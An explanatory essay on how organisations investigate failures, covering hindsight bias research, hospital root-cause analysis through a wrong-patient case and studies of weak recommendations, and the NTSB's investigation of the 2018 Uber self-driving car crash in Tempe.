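# Incident analysis: how organisations investigate failures, and the expertise it takes to learn from them

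## What incident analysis is and why hindsight makes it difficult

Incident analysis is reconstructing and explaining a failure so that the people who run a system understand it better and can change it. Hospitals, railways, airlines and software companies all do it, under different names. A hospital may call it a root-cause analysis or a safety review, and a software company may call it a postmortem.

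An incident is an unplanned event that caused harm or disruption, or that broke a limit the organisation had set. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Injecting a patient with the wrong drug is an incident, but if a colleague reads the label in time, the nurse's mistake is a near miss, and an analyst can learn much the same from it. Analysts look for contributing factors, which are conditions that made the event possible or worse but were not enough to cause it alone. For example, the nurse may have been covering two wards, and the two drugs may have come in similar boxes. The similar boxes are also a latent condition, a weakness already in the system before the event, often because of a decision made by someone far from the work itself, such as a purchasing department's decision to change supplier.

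Incident response is separate from incident analysis. Responders contain the damage while it is still going on, and they can succeed without understanding what caused it. A software team can get its service running again by rolling back a bad change, but the software vendor Atlassian notes in *What is an incident postmortem?* that this doesn't explain the failure.

### The stages of an analysis

Investigators begin by securing evidence before it disappears. *Systems Analysis of Clinical Incidents* (Vincent, Adams and colleagues, 2024) sets out the London Protocol, a method for investigating incidents in hospitals. It advises reviewers to collect medical records, the staff rota, written procedures and physical items such as medication bottles and intravenous tubing, and to take statements from staff while the details are still fresh. Software investigators collect logs, chat messages and the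 history of code changes. Investigators then use this material to build a timeline, noting where accounts disagree.

A timeline shows what people did, but to find out why, investigators have to talk to them, preferably in private and away from the place of work. Vincent and colleagues have the interviewee first describe the events from their own perspective, then what went well and where problems arose, then the conditions behind each problem, and lastly how colleagues handled the aftermath. They allow 20 to 30 minutes and warn that cross-examination makes people defensive.

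The next step is to explain why the incident happened, which takes the most judgement. The London Protocol groups contributing factors under eight headings: the patient, the individual member of staff, the task, the team, the technology, the working environment, the organisation, and the organisation's regulators and finances. Reviewers are meant to go through all eight because it is easy to stop at the first plausible one. No rule sets how far back they should look. In one of the protocol's examples, a baby is born in very poor condition after an emergency Caesarean. The bigger problem may have been too little monitoring during the pregnancy, which reviewers would miss if they examined only the obvious period, the last few hours of labour.

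Then somebody writes it up, and the organisation holds a review. Software companies tend to make this meeting a central part of the process. In Howie, a guide that the company Jeli released in 2021 and PagerDuty now hosts, the investigator writes a draft for participants to correct, leads a meeting about the narrative and two to five themes, and finishes the report afterwards. The choice of actions can wait for a separate meeting.

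Vincent and colleagues call recommendations the most difficult part of a review. A large healthcare organisation that reviews many incidents can accumulate hundreds of recommendations in a year and be unable to check whether they worked. To be followed up, each action therefore needs at least a name and a date, as the UK Ministry of Justice requires in its *Blameless Post-Incident Review Process*.

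Investigators revisit earlier steps as they learn more. A late interview can send them back to the records or show that the timeline started too late. *The Howie Guide* (2021), a post on a Netflix engineer's blog, Surfing Complexity, points out that every investigation includes timelines, one-on-one interviews and narratives, but the questions worth asking depend on what the investigator has learned so far. This is one reason a template can only partly guide an investigation.

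### Active failures, latent conditions and Swiss cheese

Much of this practice rests on the psychologist James Reason's model of accidents. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, separates active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule violations of people in direct contact with the patient or the machine. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, procedure writers and managers leave in the system, where they may lie dormant for years. Layers of defence, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained people and procedures, stand between a hazard and its victims. Each layer is like a slice of Swiss cheese, except that the holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, but an accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and let the hazard through. Active failures make short-lived holes, while latent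 conditions make lasting ones and, through understaffing or fatigue, also make active failures more likely. At Chernobyl, for example, the operators broke procedure and switched off one safety system after another. Reason argues that virtually every such act has a history that runs back in time and up through the organisation, so an investigation that stops at the operators' actions leaves in place the conditions that produce more failures.

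*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* explains that the assumptions in an accident model shape the procedure of an analysis and, through it, the results. Four of the five dominoes in the 1930s domino model mainly concern the person at fault, so an analyst using it will look for such a person. Reason's model directs the search further up the organisation, but it doesn't correct for hindsight, because the analyst already knows the outcome.

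### Two experiments on knowing the outcome

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to judge it more foreseeable than it was. In the classic demonstration from 1975, Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know (*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, reprinted as Fischhoff, 2003). One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000 but fought bravely on ground that suited them, and the British officers learned caution only after several defeats.

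One group read the passage alone. Four other groups read it with an extra sentence announcing how the war ended, a different ending for each group, so that three of the four read something false. Everybody then estimated the probability of each ending in the light of the passage. The English-speaking students, 20 to a group, gave these averages:

| Ending | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this ending happened |
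|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six tests, covering four events, in which people read about an event and were told one of several possible endings. They rated the ending they read as more likely than people who were told no ending did, whichever ending it was. This held in all 24 comparisons, with an average difference of 10.8 percentage points, and the odds people gave to the reported ending roughly doubled.

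The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each fact in the passage had mattered. In a Hebrew-speaking class, the fact that the officers learned caution late scored 4.28 among students who read no ending and 5.78 among those who read that the British won. This may be the more worrying result for an incident analyst, because a timeline includes only the facts that somebody thought relevant.

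Fischhoff grants that it can be reasonable to raise a probability after learning what happened, because an outcome can teach a person something real about the situation. But his later experiments showed that people have difficulty setting the outcome aside. He told 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as if they had not known it. On average, they still rated that ending 9.2 points more probable than people who did not know it, little better than the earlier difference of 10.8 points. In a third experiment, students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who knew an ending overestimated the probability the others had given it by 8.7 points. A reviewer deciding what a nurse should have seen is doing much the same task.

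Later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures, and one of the failures is a preregistered study from 2025. The success, with 890 participants, repeated the experiment in which people try to set aside what they know, which is the version closest to an investigator's position. The effect therefore deserves to be taken seriously, but there is no good reason to assume it would be "about ten points" in a hospital review.

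Outcome bias, which is closely related to hindsight bias, is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by how things turned out. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) tested for it among anaesthetists in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*. They took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone badly, some with temporary injury and some with permanent injury. For each case they wrote a second version that changed only the severity of the injury, from temporary to permanent or the reverse. They randomly divided the original and altered cases into two sets and asked 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study, to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

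The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 when it was changed from permanent to temporary. Severity made a significant difference in 15 of the 21 pairs, even though the reviewers were experts in the work they were judging. They relied on their own sense of prudent practice, so explicit criteria might have reduced the effect.

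Organisations mostly investigate what ended badly, so their reviewers usually know that the outcome was bad, which is the condition that lowered the ratings. Vincent and colleagues recommend reviewing near misses and rescues as well, because they are instructive and provoke less shame. Knowing the outcome would probably also bias reviewers less in these cases.

### "They should have noticed"

Here is how hindsight gets into a report, in an invented case. An online shop goes down at 03:40 because its database has filled the disk. The investigator finds that a disk warning reached the on-call engineer at 01:15, and writes:

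> The on-call engineer should have noticed the disk warning at 01:15.

The warning did arrive, so the sentence looks like a finding. Yet it describes something that did not happen, and it contains nothing about what did. After an interview and another look at the logs, the investigator rewrites it:

> At 01:15 the engineer had 14 open alerts and was working on failed payments, which the alert screen ranked highest. The disk warning had appeared almost every night that month and had cleared when a clean-up job ran at 02:00. That night the job did not run, and nothing on her screen showed this.

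The rewritten version follows the principle of local rationality, that people's actions made sense to them given what they knew, wanted and attended to at the time. It is also more useful, because it leads the company to ask why it tolerated a nightly false alarm and why a clean-up job could fail without alerting anyone, whereas the first version leads to a reminder to watch the alerts. A commentary printed with Fischhoff's paper quotes the safety researcher David Woods and colleagues, who say that reviewers who know the outcome miss the uncertainties, trade-offs and competing demands on attention. The rewritten version restores these, and the investigator could learn most of them only by asking her.

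Specific, neutral wording also helps. Vincent and colleagues reject "poor communication" as a finding because it is vague and judgemental, and prefer a plain statement that nobody had told the surgeon about the patient's latex allergy.

Explaining why an action made sense to the person who took it leaves open whether it was acceptable, and Vincent and colleagues want any culpable behaviour handled in a separate process. Reason cites a judgement from aviation maintenance that about 90% of quality lapses were blameless, which means the rest were not. Withholding blame during the analysis has a practical purpose, because people who fear punishment stop reporting and the organisation loses its evidence.

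Hindsight remains a problem when the search moves from the nurse to her managers. An analyst who says "management should have seen that the ward was understaffed" is still judging with knowledge of the outcome. Reason says that the decisions behind latent conditions need not have been mistakes, and managers had their own pressures and their own partial view. An analyst who accepts local rationality as an explanation for the nurse's actions but not for the managers' has only shifted the blame. Analysts still need hindsight, because knowing the outcome shows them where to look. The skill is to use that knowledge to choose which moments to study and then set it aside when explaining them, which Fischhoff's students could not do when asked.

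### Fixing the fault and learning about the system

If the shop adds disk space and repairs the clean-up job, it has rightly fixed the fault. But it may still not know how many other alerts its engineers have learned to ignore.

Software postmortems focus mostly on fixes. *Beyond the ‘Fix-It’ Treadmill*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the typical postmortem as a one-hour meeting in which the last ten minutes go to a list of things to repair. In an industry survey, 91% of respondents considered such lists the core purpose of a postmortem. The article contrasts this with a three-month observation of twelve engineers at a company with a strong record, where people used incident reports largely to correct their mental picture of the system.

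One of its cases shows the difference. A security engineer switched off some options in a networking library that the whole company used. Days later, another team deployed a new version of its service, which triggered an outage. Restoring the service would have been enough to close the incident, but the analysis also showed that the security team had no data on which versions of its library were in use. The security team began tracking them and talking to teams still on old versions about why they hadn't upgraded. The evidence comes from a single company, chosen because it performed well. It shows that people can use incidents this way, but not how much doing so reduces later failures.

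Organisations do not necessarily want this. Surfing Complexity's *Incident analysis as guerrilla case study research* argues that they are really paying for closure, the feeling that the failure is understood and will not recur, and that analysts use this wish to get time to study how work is really done. Vincent and colleagues are more diplomatic but want something similar. Once the patient and family have their explanation, they want the incident to serve as a window on the healthcare system. They also report that hospital analyses are often poor, and that the senior managers who lead some of them quite possibly lack the skills.

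Behind these complaints is a stronger claim. Researchers and practitioners have argued that, in hospitals and software companies alike, meaningful learning from incidents needs an environment and expertise that most organisations do not have. We can test this against real investigations. If the claim is right, we should find that good investigations depend on people with identifiable skills and on institutions that give them time, access and some protection. We should also find that organisations that adopt the forms without such people go on producing lists of repairs. The claim is wrong if any conscientious manager can do nearly as well with a sensible template.

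## A procedure on the wrong patient: root-cause analysis in hospitals

Hospitals are a good place to test that claim because they share a standard method, root-cause analysis (RCA), and researchers have studied what it produces. RCA is a family of methods in which investigators work back from an event to its underlying causes and then recommend actions. *The Wrong Patient* (Chassin and Becher, 2002) describes a real case in unusual detail. Chassin and Becher did not work at the hospital, but they had the facts of the case and the results of the hospital's own RCA.

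### What happened to Joan Morris

Joan Morris (a pseudonym), aged 67, had come to a teaching hospital because of two aneurysms, weak bulges in the arteries of her brain. Doctors treated one and planned to send her home the next day. After the treatment she went to the oncology floor instead of returning to the telemetry unit, where staff monitor patients' hearts. Jane Morrison (also a pseudonym), aged 77, was still on the telemetry unit. She was waiting for an electrophysiology study, in which doctors pass a catheter into the heart and stimulate it electrically. The hospital had already postponed the study for two days, and she was first on the morning's list.

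At 6:15 a nurse in the electrophysiology laboratory phoned the telemetry unit and asked for "patient Morrison". Whoever answered told her, wrongly, that the patient had moved to oncology. She called oncology, where somebody confirmed that the patient was there and agreed to send her down. Ms Morris's nurse was near the end of her shift. She had heard nothing about a heart study and the chart contained no order for one, but she assumed somebody had arranged it. Ms Morris said she knew nothing about it, did not want it and felt sick. The nurse told her she could refuse when she got to the laboratory.

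She objected again in the laboratory, so the nurse there paged the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge, who spoke to her by telephone. He had met Jane Morrison briefly the night before and was somewhat surprised that she was now reluctant, but he didn't realise he was talking to a different patient. He prescribed something for the nausea and told the nurse that the patient had agreed to go ahead. According to the schedule she had already consented, but her chart contained no consent form. The nurse called the fellow, a doctor training in the specialty, who was due to perform the study. He was surprised at how little relevant information the chart contained, and then had Ms Morris sign a new form, which also covered possibly implanting a defibrillator and a pacemaker.

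At 7:30 a neurosurgery resident came down and demanded to know why "my patient" was there. A nurse explained that the patient had already lost her slot twice, and he left, assuming that his senior had ordered the study without telling him. The fellow began the procedure at about 8:00. The attending stood at a console outside the room and could not see the patient's face. Some time after 8:30 the telemetry unit rang to ask why nobody had sent for Jane Morrison, and a laboratory nurse told the unit to send her at ten. At about the same time the charge nurse noticed that "Joan Morris" matched no name on the morning's list. She asked the fellow, who replied, "This is our patient." He was at a difficult point in the procedure, so she let the matter drop. After 9:00 a radiologist who had found Ms Morris's room empty rang to ask about her. The attending then looked at the chart, and the team stopped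 the study. Ms Morris was in stable condition and went home the next day, and the attending explained the error to her and her family.

Chassin and Becher counted at least 17 distinct errors, none of which could have caused the event alone. Behind these errors they saw a few latent conditions. Staff either had no standard procedure for verifying a patient's identity or did not follow one. They passed on information badly, and nobody listened carefully to the patient. The laboratory's computer could not exchange data with the rest of the hospital. Chassin and Becher also suspect a "culture of low expectations", in which staff were so used to missing orders and poorly informed patients that they took each warning for another such lapse. Both admit that hindsight may have led them to expect too much of the people involved.

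### Applying root-cause analysis to the case

The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015) sets out how an American hospital should run such an analysis. It came after Ms Morris's case, but some of its main tools come from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans and had these tools by 2001.

The hospital first needs a team of four to six people. At least one should know the kind of work under review, another should be new to it and able to ask naive questions, and the leader should know the RCA process well. For Ms Morris's case, the team might include an electrophysiology nurse who was off duty that day, a ward nurse from another floor, someone from IT and a patient representative. People who took part in the event should not join, because they may feel guilty or steer the others away from their own role, but the team should interview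 them. It should also interview Ms Morris, since she was the first to point out that something was wrong.

Next, the team draws a flow diagram, a chain of boxes in chronological order with the conditions at each step written beside the box. It compares what happened with what should have happened and looks for gaps. One gap comes at the start, because the hospital never identified who answered the 6:15 call. Ms Morris had moved from telemetry to oncology, so this person may have heard only "Morris". The diagram would also show that the mix-up took about five minutes and that staff then had nearly three hours to discover it, so a team that investigated only the telephone call would miss most of the case.

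Many teams collect contributing factors on a fishbone diagram, which has the event at the head and a bone for each category of cause. The VA's list of 75 prompting questions offers suitable categories. The team would enter the request for a patient by surname alone under communication, and the nurse being at the end of her shift under fatigue and scheduling. For that second category, it would also have to ask whether the resident and the fellow had been up all night, which Chassin and Becher did not know. The separate computer goes under equipment, the missing identity check under procedures, and the consent form, a safeguard that failed, under barriers. Like the London Protocol's eight headings, the categories widen the search, but the finished diagram only sorts the factors. It doesn't explain how they affected each other, for instance that a missing order didn't alarm the nurse because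 orders were probably often missing.

### Two honest chains of five whys

The five whys is the simplest tool. The analyst asks why the event happened, then asks why about each answer, for about five rounds. The two chains below start from the same question about Ms Morris. Several of the links are guesses that a real team would have to check in interviews.

| Question | Chain that follows the telephone call | Chain that follows the missed warnings |
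|---|---|---|
| Why did Ms Morris have another patient's heart study? | Oncology sent her down when the laboratory rang for "patient Morrison". | Nobody stopped it, although she objected and several staff were puzzled. |
| Why? | The laboratory nurse had to find her patient by telephone. | Each of them thought of an ordinary explanation, such as an order nobody had mentioned. |
| Why? | Her computer did not show where the patient was. | Missing orders and uninformed patients were nothing unusual. |
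| Why? | It could not exchange data with the hospital's main system. | Senior doctors often did not tell nurses and junior doctors their plans. |
| Why? | The hospital had let separate home-made systems grow up. | Nobody had the job of passing on the plan for a short-stay patient. |
| "Root cause" | Fragmented computer systems | Poor teamwork |
| Likely action | Connect the systems | Train staff to communicate |

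Both chains are reasonable, but they would lead the hospital to spend its money on different things. Neither reaches the missing identity check, which Chassin and Becher believe could have prevented the event at several points. Most of the questions have more than one true answer, and the method has no rule for choosing among them or for knowing when to stop, so the findings depend on what the analyst already thinks is important. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) make a related objection in *The problem with root cause analysis*, that the five whys favours a chronological story over a wider view of the system. A team can draw several branching chains, but it is then using a cause-and-effect diagram.

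### Writing the causes down

The VA has five rules for causal statements, which it adapted from a 1999 report on maintenance errors in aviation. Each statement has to name a cause, its effect, and the event that the effect made more likely. Applied to Ms Morris, the rules work like this:

- Show the link between cause and effect. "The nurse was at the end of her shift" explains nothing until the team adds what followed from it.
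- Describe specifically what happened, as the London Protocol also advises. "Communication was poor" becomes "the laboratory nurse asked for the patient by surname only".
- Give every human error a preceding cause. "The nurse took the wrong patient" is where the team should start asking questions.
- Give every breach of procedure a preceding cause too. If the hospital required a signed order before a patient left the floor, the team must find out why staff sent patients without one.
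- Treat a failure to act as a cause only if the person had a duty to act. The neurosurgery resident could have checked the name on the schedule, but if this was not his job, his failure to do so is not a cause.

A statement that follows all five rules might read:

> Nobody in the laboratory had the task of matching a patient's wristband to the schedule, so staff relied on what colleagues had told them, which made them more likely to begin a procedure on the wrong patient.

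This is much better than "staff failed to identify the patient", and it makes the remedy almost obvious. But a team can follow every rule and still be wrong, so the Foundation wants the report to include evidence for each factor. To support a statement about low expectations, for example, somebody would need to ask the ward nurse how often she had sent patients to procedures without an order, in a way that made her feel able to answer honestly.

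### Ranking the actions

The VA's action hierarchy ranks corrective actions by how much they rely on people remembering to do the right thing. The VA modelled it on a similar ranking in worker safety, where removing a hazard comes above warning people about it. Some possible actions for this case would rank as follows:

| Possible action | Strength |
|---|---|
| Remind staff to check wristbands, or retrain the laboratory's nurses | Weaker |
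| Use a checklist before each procedure, with a named person reading out the wristband | Intermediate |
| Add a software alert for patients with similar names | Intermediate |
| Block the procedure until a scanned wristband matches the schedule | Stronger |

The grades depend partly on judgement. A standard protocol for verifying identity, the missing defence that most concerned Chassin and Becher, could count as a new policy (weaker), a checklist (intermediate) or a standardised process (stronger), depending on who does the grading and how the hospital writes the protocol. Grading technology is also uncertain because, as Chassin and Becher point out, bar codes on wristbands still need a particular person whose job is to scan them. The hierarchy is best read as an informed prediction about which actions will last, and the studies that grade hospitals' recommendations share this uncertainty.

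### What the 2015 guidance tried to repair

By 2015 the Foundation's expert panel thought that few hospitals were doing RCA well. Hospitals had no standard way to do it, and some had the same event again after analysing it. The panel also disliked the name, which suggests a single root cause and makes analysis sound like the goal. One of the panel's chairs, James Bagian, told Fierce Healthcare that without real action an RCA is "essentially a waste of everyone's time". The panel kept the term because hospitals were used to it, but added a second A, for action, making it RCA2, or "RCA squared".

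Most of the changes concern what happens before and after the analysis. Many hospitals investigated only events that had harmed somebody, but the panel wanted them to choose events by risk. The guidance reproduces the VA's scoring matrix, in which a reviewer rates both an event's actual harm and its worst plausible outcome. The more severe rating is then combined with how often such an event is likely to occur. Ms Morris spent an extra night in hospital, which is only "moderate" harm and would usually get the lowest score. But putting a catheter in the wrong patient's heart could plausibly kill the patient. A potentially catastrophic event gets the top score and a full review however rare it is, even if it was a near miss.

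The panel wanted each review to begin within 72 hours and finish within 45 days, with staff taking part in paid working time. Every review should produce at least one intermediate or stronger action, and each action needs a name, a date and a measure. The measure may only record that the change took place, but the panel also wanted outcome measures, which show whether it worked. The chief executive should approve each action or explain a refusal in writing, so that a team can propose expensive actions without guessing what management will accept. A report that blames an individual or contains only weaker actions is a sign that the process is failing.

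These are sensible changes, particularly the link to someone who can spend money. But several of the panel's suggested measures of a good programme are easy to satisfy on paper. For example, a team could raise the percentage of reviews with a stronger or intermediate action by adding a checklist to every report. The panel also asks for a skilled leader and for members with a basic understanding of human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and procedures, but hospitals still have to find or train these people.

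### What hospital teams actually recommend

Since 1997, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required them to carry out RCAs after the most serious events. Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, examined all 302 RCAs of reportable events from 2001 to 2008 at one 750-bed teaching hospital in New York State. The teams proposed solutions in only 106 of them. In the others, they decided that care had met the standard and no action was necessary. Some of those patients may well have suffered complications that nobody could have prevented, but it is striking that about two thirds of the analyses produced no proposed solutions.

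Kellogg and colleagues counted 499 proposed solutions in the 106 remaining RCAs. (Their abstract gives 731, but the percentages and the table match 499.) Training was the most common at 20.0%, followed by changes to a process at 19.6% and reinforcement of an existing policy at 15.2%. Training, counselling, and new or repeated policies together made up 51% of the solutions. Changes to the physical environment, information technology or the whole institution made up 11%.

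In one of their examples, surgeons left a sponge inside a patient. The investigating team concluded that the counting policy was "effective as written despite this occurrence", blamed human error, and proposed to re-emphasise the policy at staff meetings. In another, two patients on a unit had the same surname, and the wrong one had a lung scan. The team reported that "staff were reminded of the correct procedure for identifying patients". This case closely resembles Ms Morris's, and the hospital responded with the weakest kind of action on the VA's scale.

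Over the eight years, the hospital analysed 25 cases of objects left inside patients, and such cases kept happening. Kellogg and colleagues attribute such repetition to the kind of solutions the teams chose. They may be right, but the numbers can't prove it. There were roughly three cases a year in about 35,000 operations, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the RCAs.

Later work from elsewhere agrees with this finding, which would be thin evidence on its own because it comes from one hospital more than fifteen years ago. In *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (2018), Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues had an expert grade every recommendation from RCAs of sentinel events, the most serious category, in the public health system of Victoria, Australia, between 2010 and 2015. The study used the VA's criteria and covered 36 health services. *Grading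 recommendations for enhanced patient safety in sentinel event analysis* (2024) summarises it as covering 227 reports and finding only a small proportion of high-quality recommendations. The 2024 paper also describes a survey in which most of the Dutch hospital executives responsible for patient safety said that sentinel events recurred, and thought weak recommendations might be part of the reason.

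*Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a 2023 review of the research on local investigations, provides the broadest figure. Less than 7% of the recommendations it extracted might count as strong or directed at the system. Studies in many countries show the same tendency, so national culture or the design of a particular health service is unlikely to explain it, according to the review. It lists investigators' lack of training and expertise among the likelier reasons.

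The term "root cause" has not restricted teams to finding a single cause. Kwok, Mah and Pang reviewed 214 RCA reports that public hospitals in Hong Kong wrote between October 2016 and September 2018, and counted 504 root causes, an average of 2.4 per report. The weakness of RCA shows more in what teams recommend.

### Badly practised or unsound?

Wu, Lipshutz and Pronovost questioned the effectiveness of RCA in medicine in 2008, and nine years later Kellogg and colleagues, who cite them, still found no robust evidence for it. Peerally and colleagues give the fullest account of what goes wrong. Their main example is a hospital where a surgeon put the wrong lens into a patient's eye during a routine cataract operation. The RCA found that two lenses had been in the operating room, one brought by an assistant and the other by the surgeon, and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote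 a protocol stressing the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens, ran training, improved its documentation and put up a poster. None of these measures kept a second lens out of the room, although the investigators had identified it as a cause. A year later a different surgeon there implanted the wrong lens in another patient, and this time the surgeon had chosen the wrong lens.

Some criticisms concern the investigators' skill. Hospitals give investigations to local staff, whereas other high-risk industries use experts who know how to interview, analyse data and think about whole systems. Local teams are also less able to design good remedies. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals implement only 45% to 70% of the proposed actions. Hospitals also often fail to tell staff what came of the investigation.

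Some problems would remain even with better-trained teams. An investigator employed by the hospital has colleagues to protect and a deadline to meet, and may stop at a cause that everybody finds convenient. Most RCAs examine one event in one organisation, so they can miss a pattern that would be obvious across many incidents. Many hazards originate with suppliers of drugs and equipment, and a hospital cannot order them to redesign their products. RCA teams tend to assign responsibility to the hospital instead, where the only available remedy may be a warning to staff.

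Peerally and colleagues nevertheless call RCA promising. They argue that healthcare borrowed it from other industries without the conditions that made it work there. They want professional investigators, more analysis across incidents and better methods for designing remedies. The newsletter Patient Safety Solutions goes further and calls RCA probably the most important learning tool for a hospital with a good safety culture. This is a practitioner's opinion, but it also makes RCA's value depend on the conditions in which it is used.

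The evidence better supports the view that root-cause analysis is badly practised than the view that it is unsound. Chassin and Becher re-examined an event that the hospital had already analysed, and their explanation went far beyond "remind staff to check". The VA's rules and hierarchy would also have shown that the New York hospital's sponge report was inadequate, since it cited human error as a factor and responded with a reminder. There is some evidence that people can learn to do better. *Improved quality of recommendations after sentinel event analysis*, a before-and-after study published in 2025, reports better recommendations after people at an international patient safety conference trained with a tool for grading and improving them. However, people who attend such conferences are probably keener than most, and better recommendations on paper do not by themselves make a ward safer.

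I would make an exception for the five whys, where the method itself is at fault, because a careful analyst can follow it correctly and still miss the most useful cause. An investigation confined to one hospital also has limits that better practice can't remove. And blaming bad practice becomes less convincing the longer the poor results continue. If hospitals in many countries get the same poor results over two decades, a method that works only in expert hands doesn't work for most of them. Nobody has run the study that would settle the question, a comparison of how much harm patients suffer after investigations by skilled and ordinary RCA teams. Kellogg and colleagues knew of no trial of the RCA process or of the solutions it generates.

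Explaining an event also takes different skills from preventing the next one. Chassin and Becher advised clinicians to be more alert to the possibility of having the wrong patient, nurses to make sure they know their short-stay patients, and hospitals to write protocols and try the teamwork training that airlines give their crews. Much of this is weaker or intermediate on the VA's scale. They acknowledged that they had found no proven way to improve communication and teamwork in healthcare. A hospital that wants stronger actions probably needs someone on the team who can redesign equipment, software or a room, as well as someone who can find out why a tired nurse believed a missing order was normal.

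## The 2018 self-driving car death in Tempe: how professional investigators work

Hospital investigators usually work for the organisation they are investigating, but in American transport a separate federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. Founded in 1967, it covers accidents in the air, at sea, on roads and railways, and in pipelines. It recommends safety measures but cannot impose them, and it does not prosecute anyone. It investigated the death of Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian recorded as killed in a collision with a self-driving car.

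At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at a place with no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber's self-driving division had fitted with its own sensors and software, and it was travelling at 39 mph when it hit Herzberg. A human operator was behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Most of what follows comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

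### The last six seconds

The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Uber's software combined their signals, classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted where it would go. It based each prediction on the object's earlier positions and on a goal it assigned according to the object's class. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other", so it treated them as stationary.

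Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but the software kept reclassifying her. When her classification briefly stayed the same, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane like the rest of the traffic.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Herzberg's class | Predicted movement |
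|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
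| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency.

The software then held off braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in an emergency. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator a chance to take over. The software did not warn her when the delay began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the crash would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to soften a collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

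The delay is the most shocking detail, but it probably mattered less than the four seconds before it, when the software missed a much better chance to slow the car. A rough calculation suggests that without the delay, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph instead of 39, because Uber also limited how quickly the software could build up braking force. When Uber later simulated the crash, a newer version of the software recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

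### The operator and her employer

An in-car camera showed that the operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her personal phone. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash. The last glance began six seconds before impact and lasted about five. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after.

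The car's operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet on which operators log problems. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. The Tempe police obtained records showing that her account had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. An investigator with only the interview would have looked for a fault in the tablet's design.

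The NTSB then asked what an attentive driver could have done. In a test four nights later, a police officer driving at 5 mph saw a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, but the officer knew somebody would be there. The Board's analysts were more cautious because the car was still coming out of a curve when its sensors first detected Herzberg, and drivers in a curve don't usually look beyond their own lane. They concluded that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to react, which was probably enough.

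The Board attributed the operator's television watching at work to automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop monitoring a machine properly when it rarely fails. She had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber had originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. In the autumn of 2017 it cut this to one, on the grounds that the new tablet made recording easier. The change also let it run more cars.

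Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video, though they found problems when they did. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the Tempe operator's video before the crash. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

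Uber had also set the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk and found that, with its own system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse.

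These were latent conditions in Reason's sense, and the NTSB traced them to how Uber had organised the division. The division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also the safety manager but had no experience in safety management. Uber trained operators to expect pedestrians crossing in the middle of the block, but its software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing there.

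### Getting to the evidence first

The Board learned of the crash the next day and sent investigators who specialised in roads, vehicles, company operations, human performance and onboard recorders. Some of them were on Mill Avenue with the police at ten at night on 22 March, and found that the street lighting made people much easier to see than the car's dark video suggested. Someone who had only watched the video could easily have concluded that no driver would have seen Herzberg in time.

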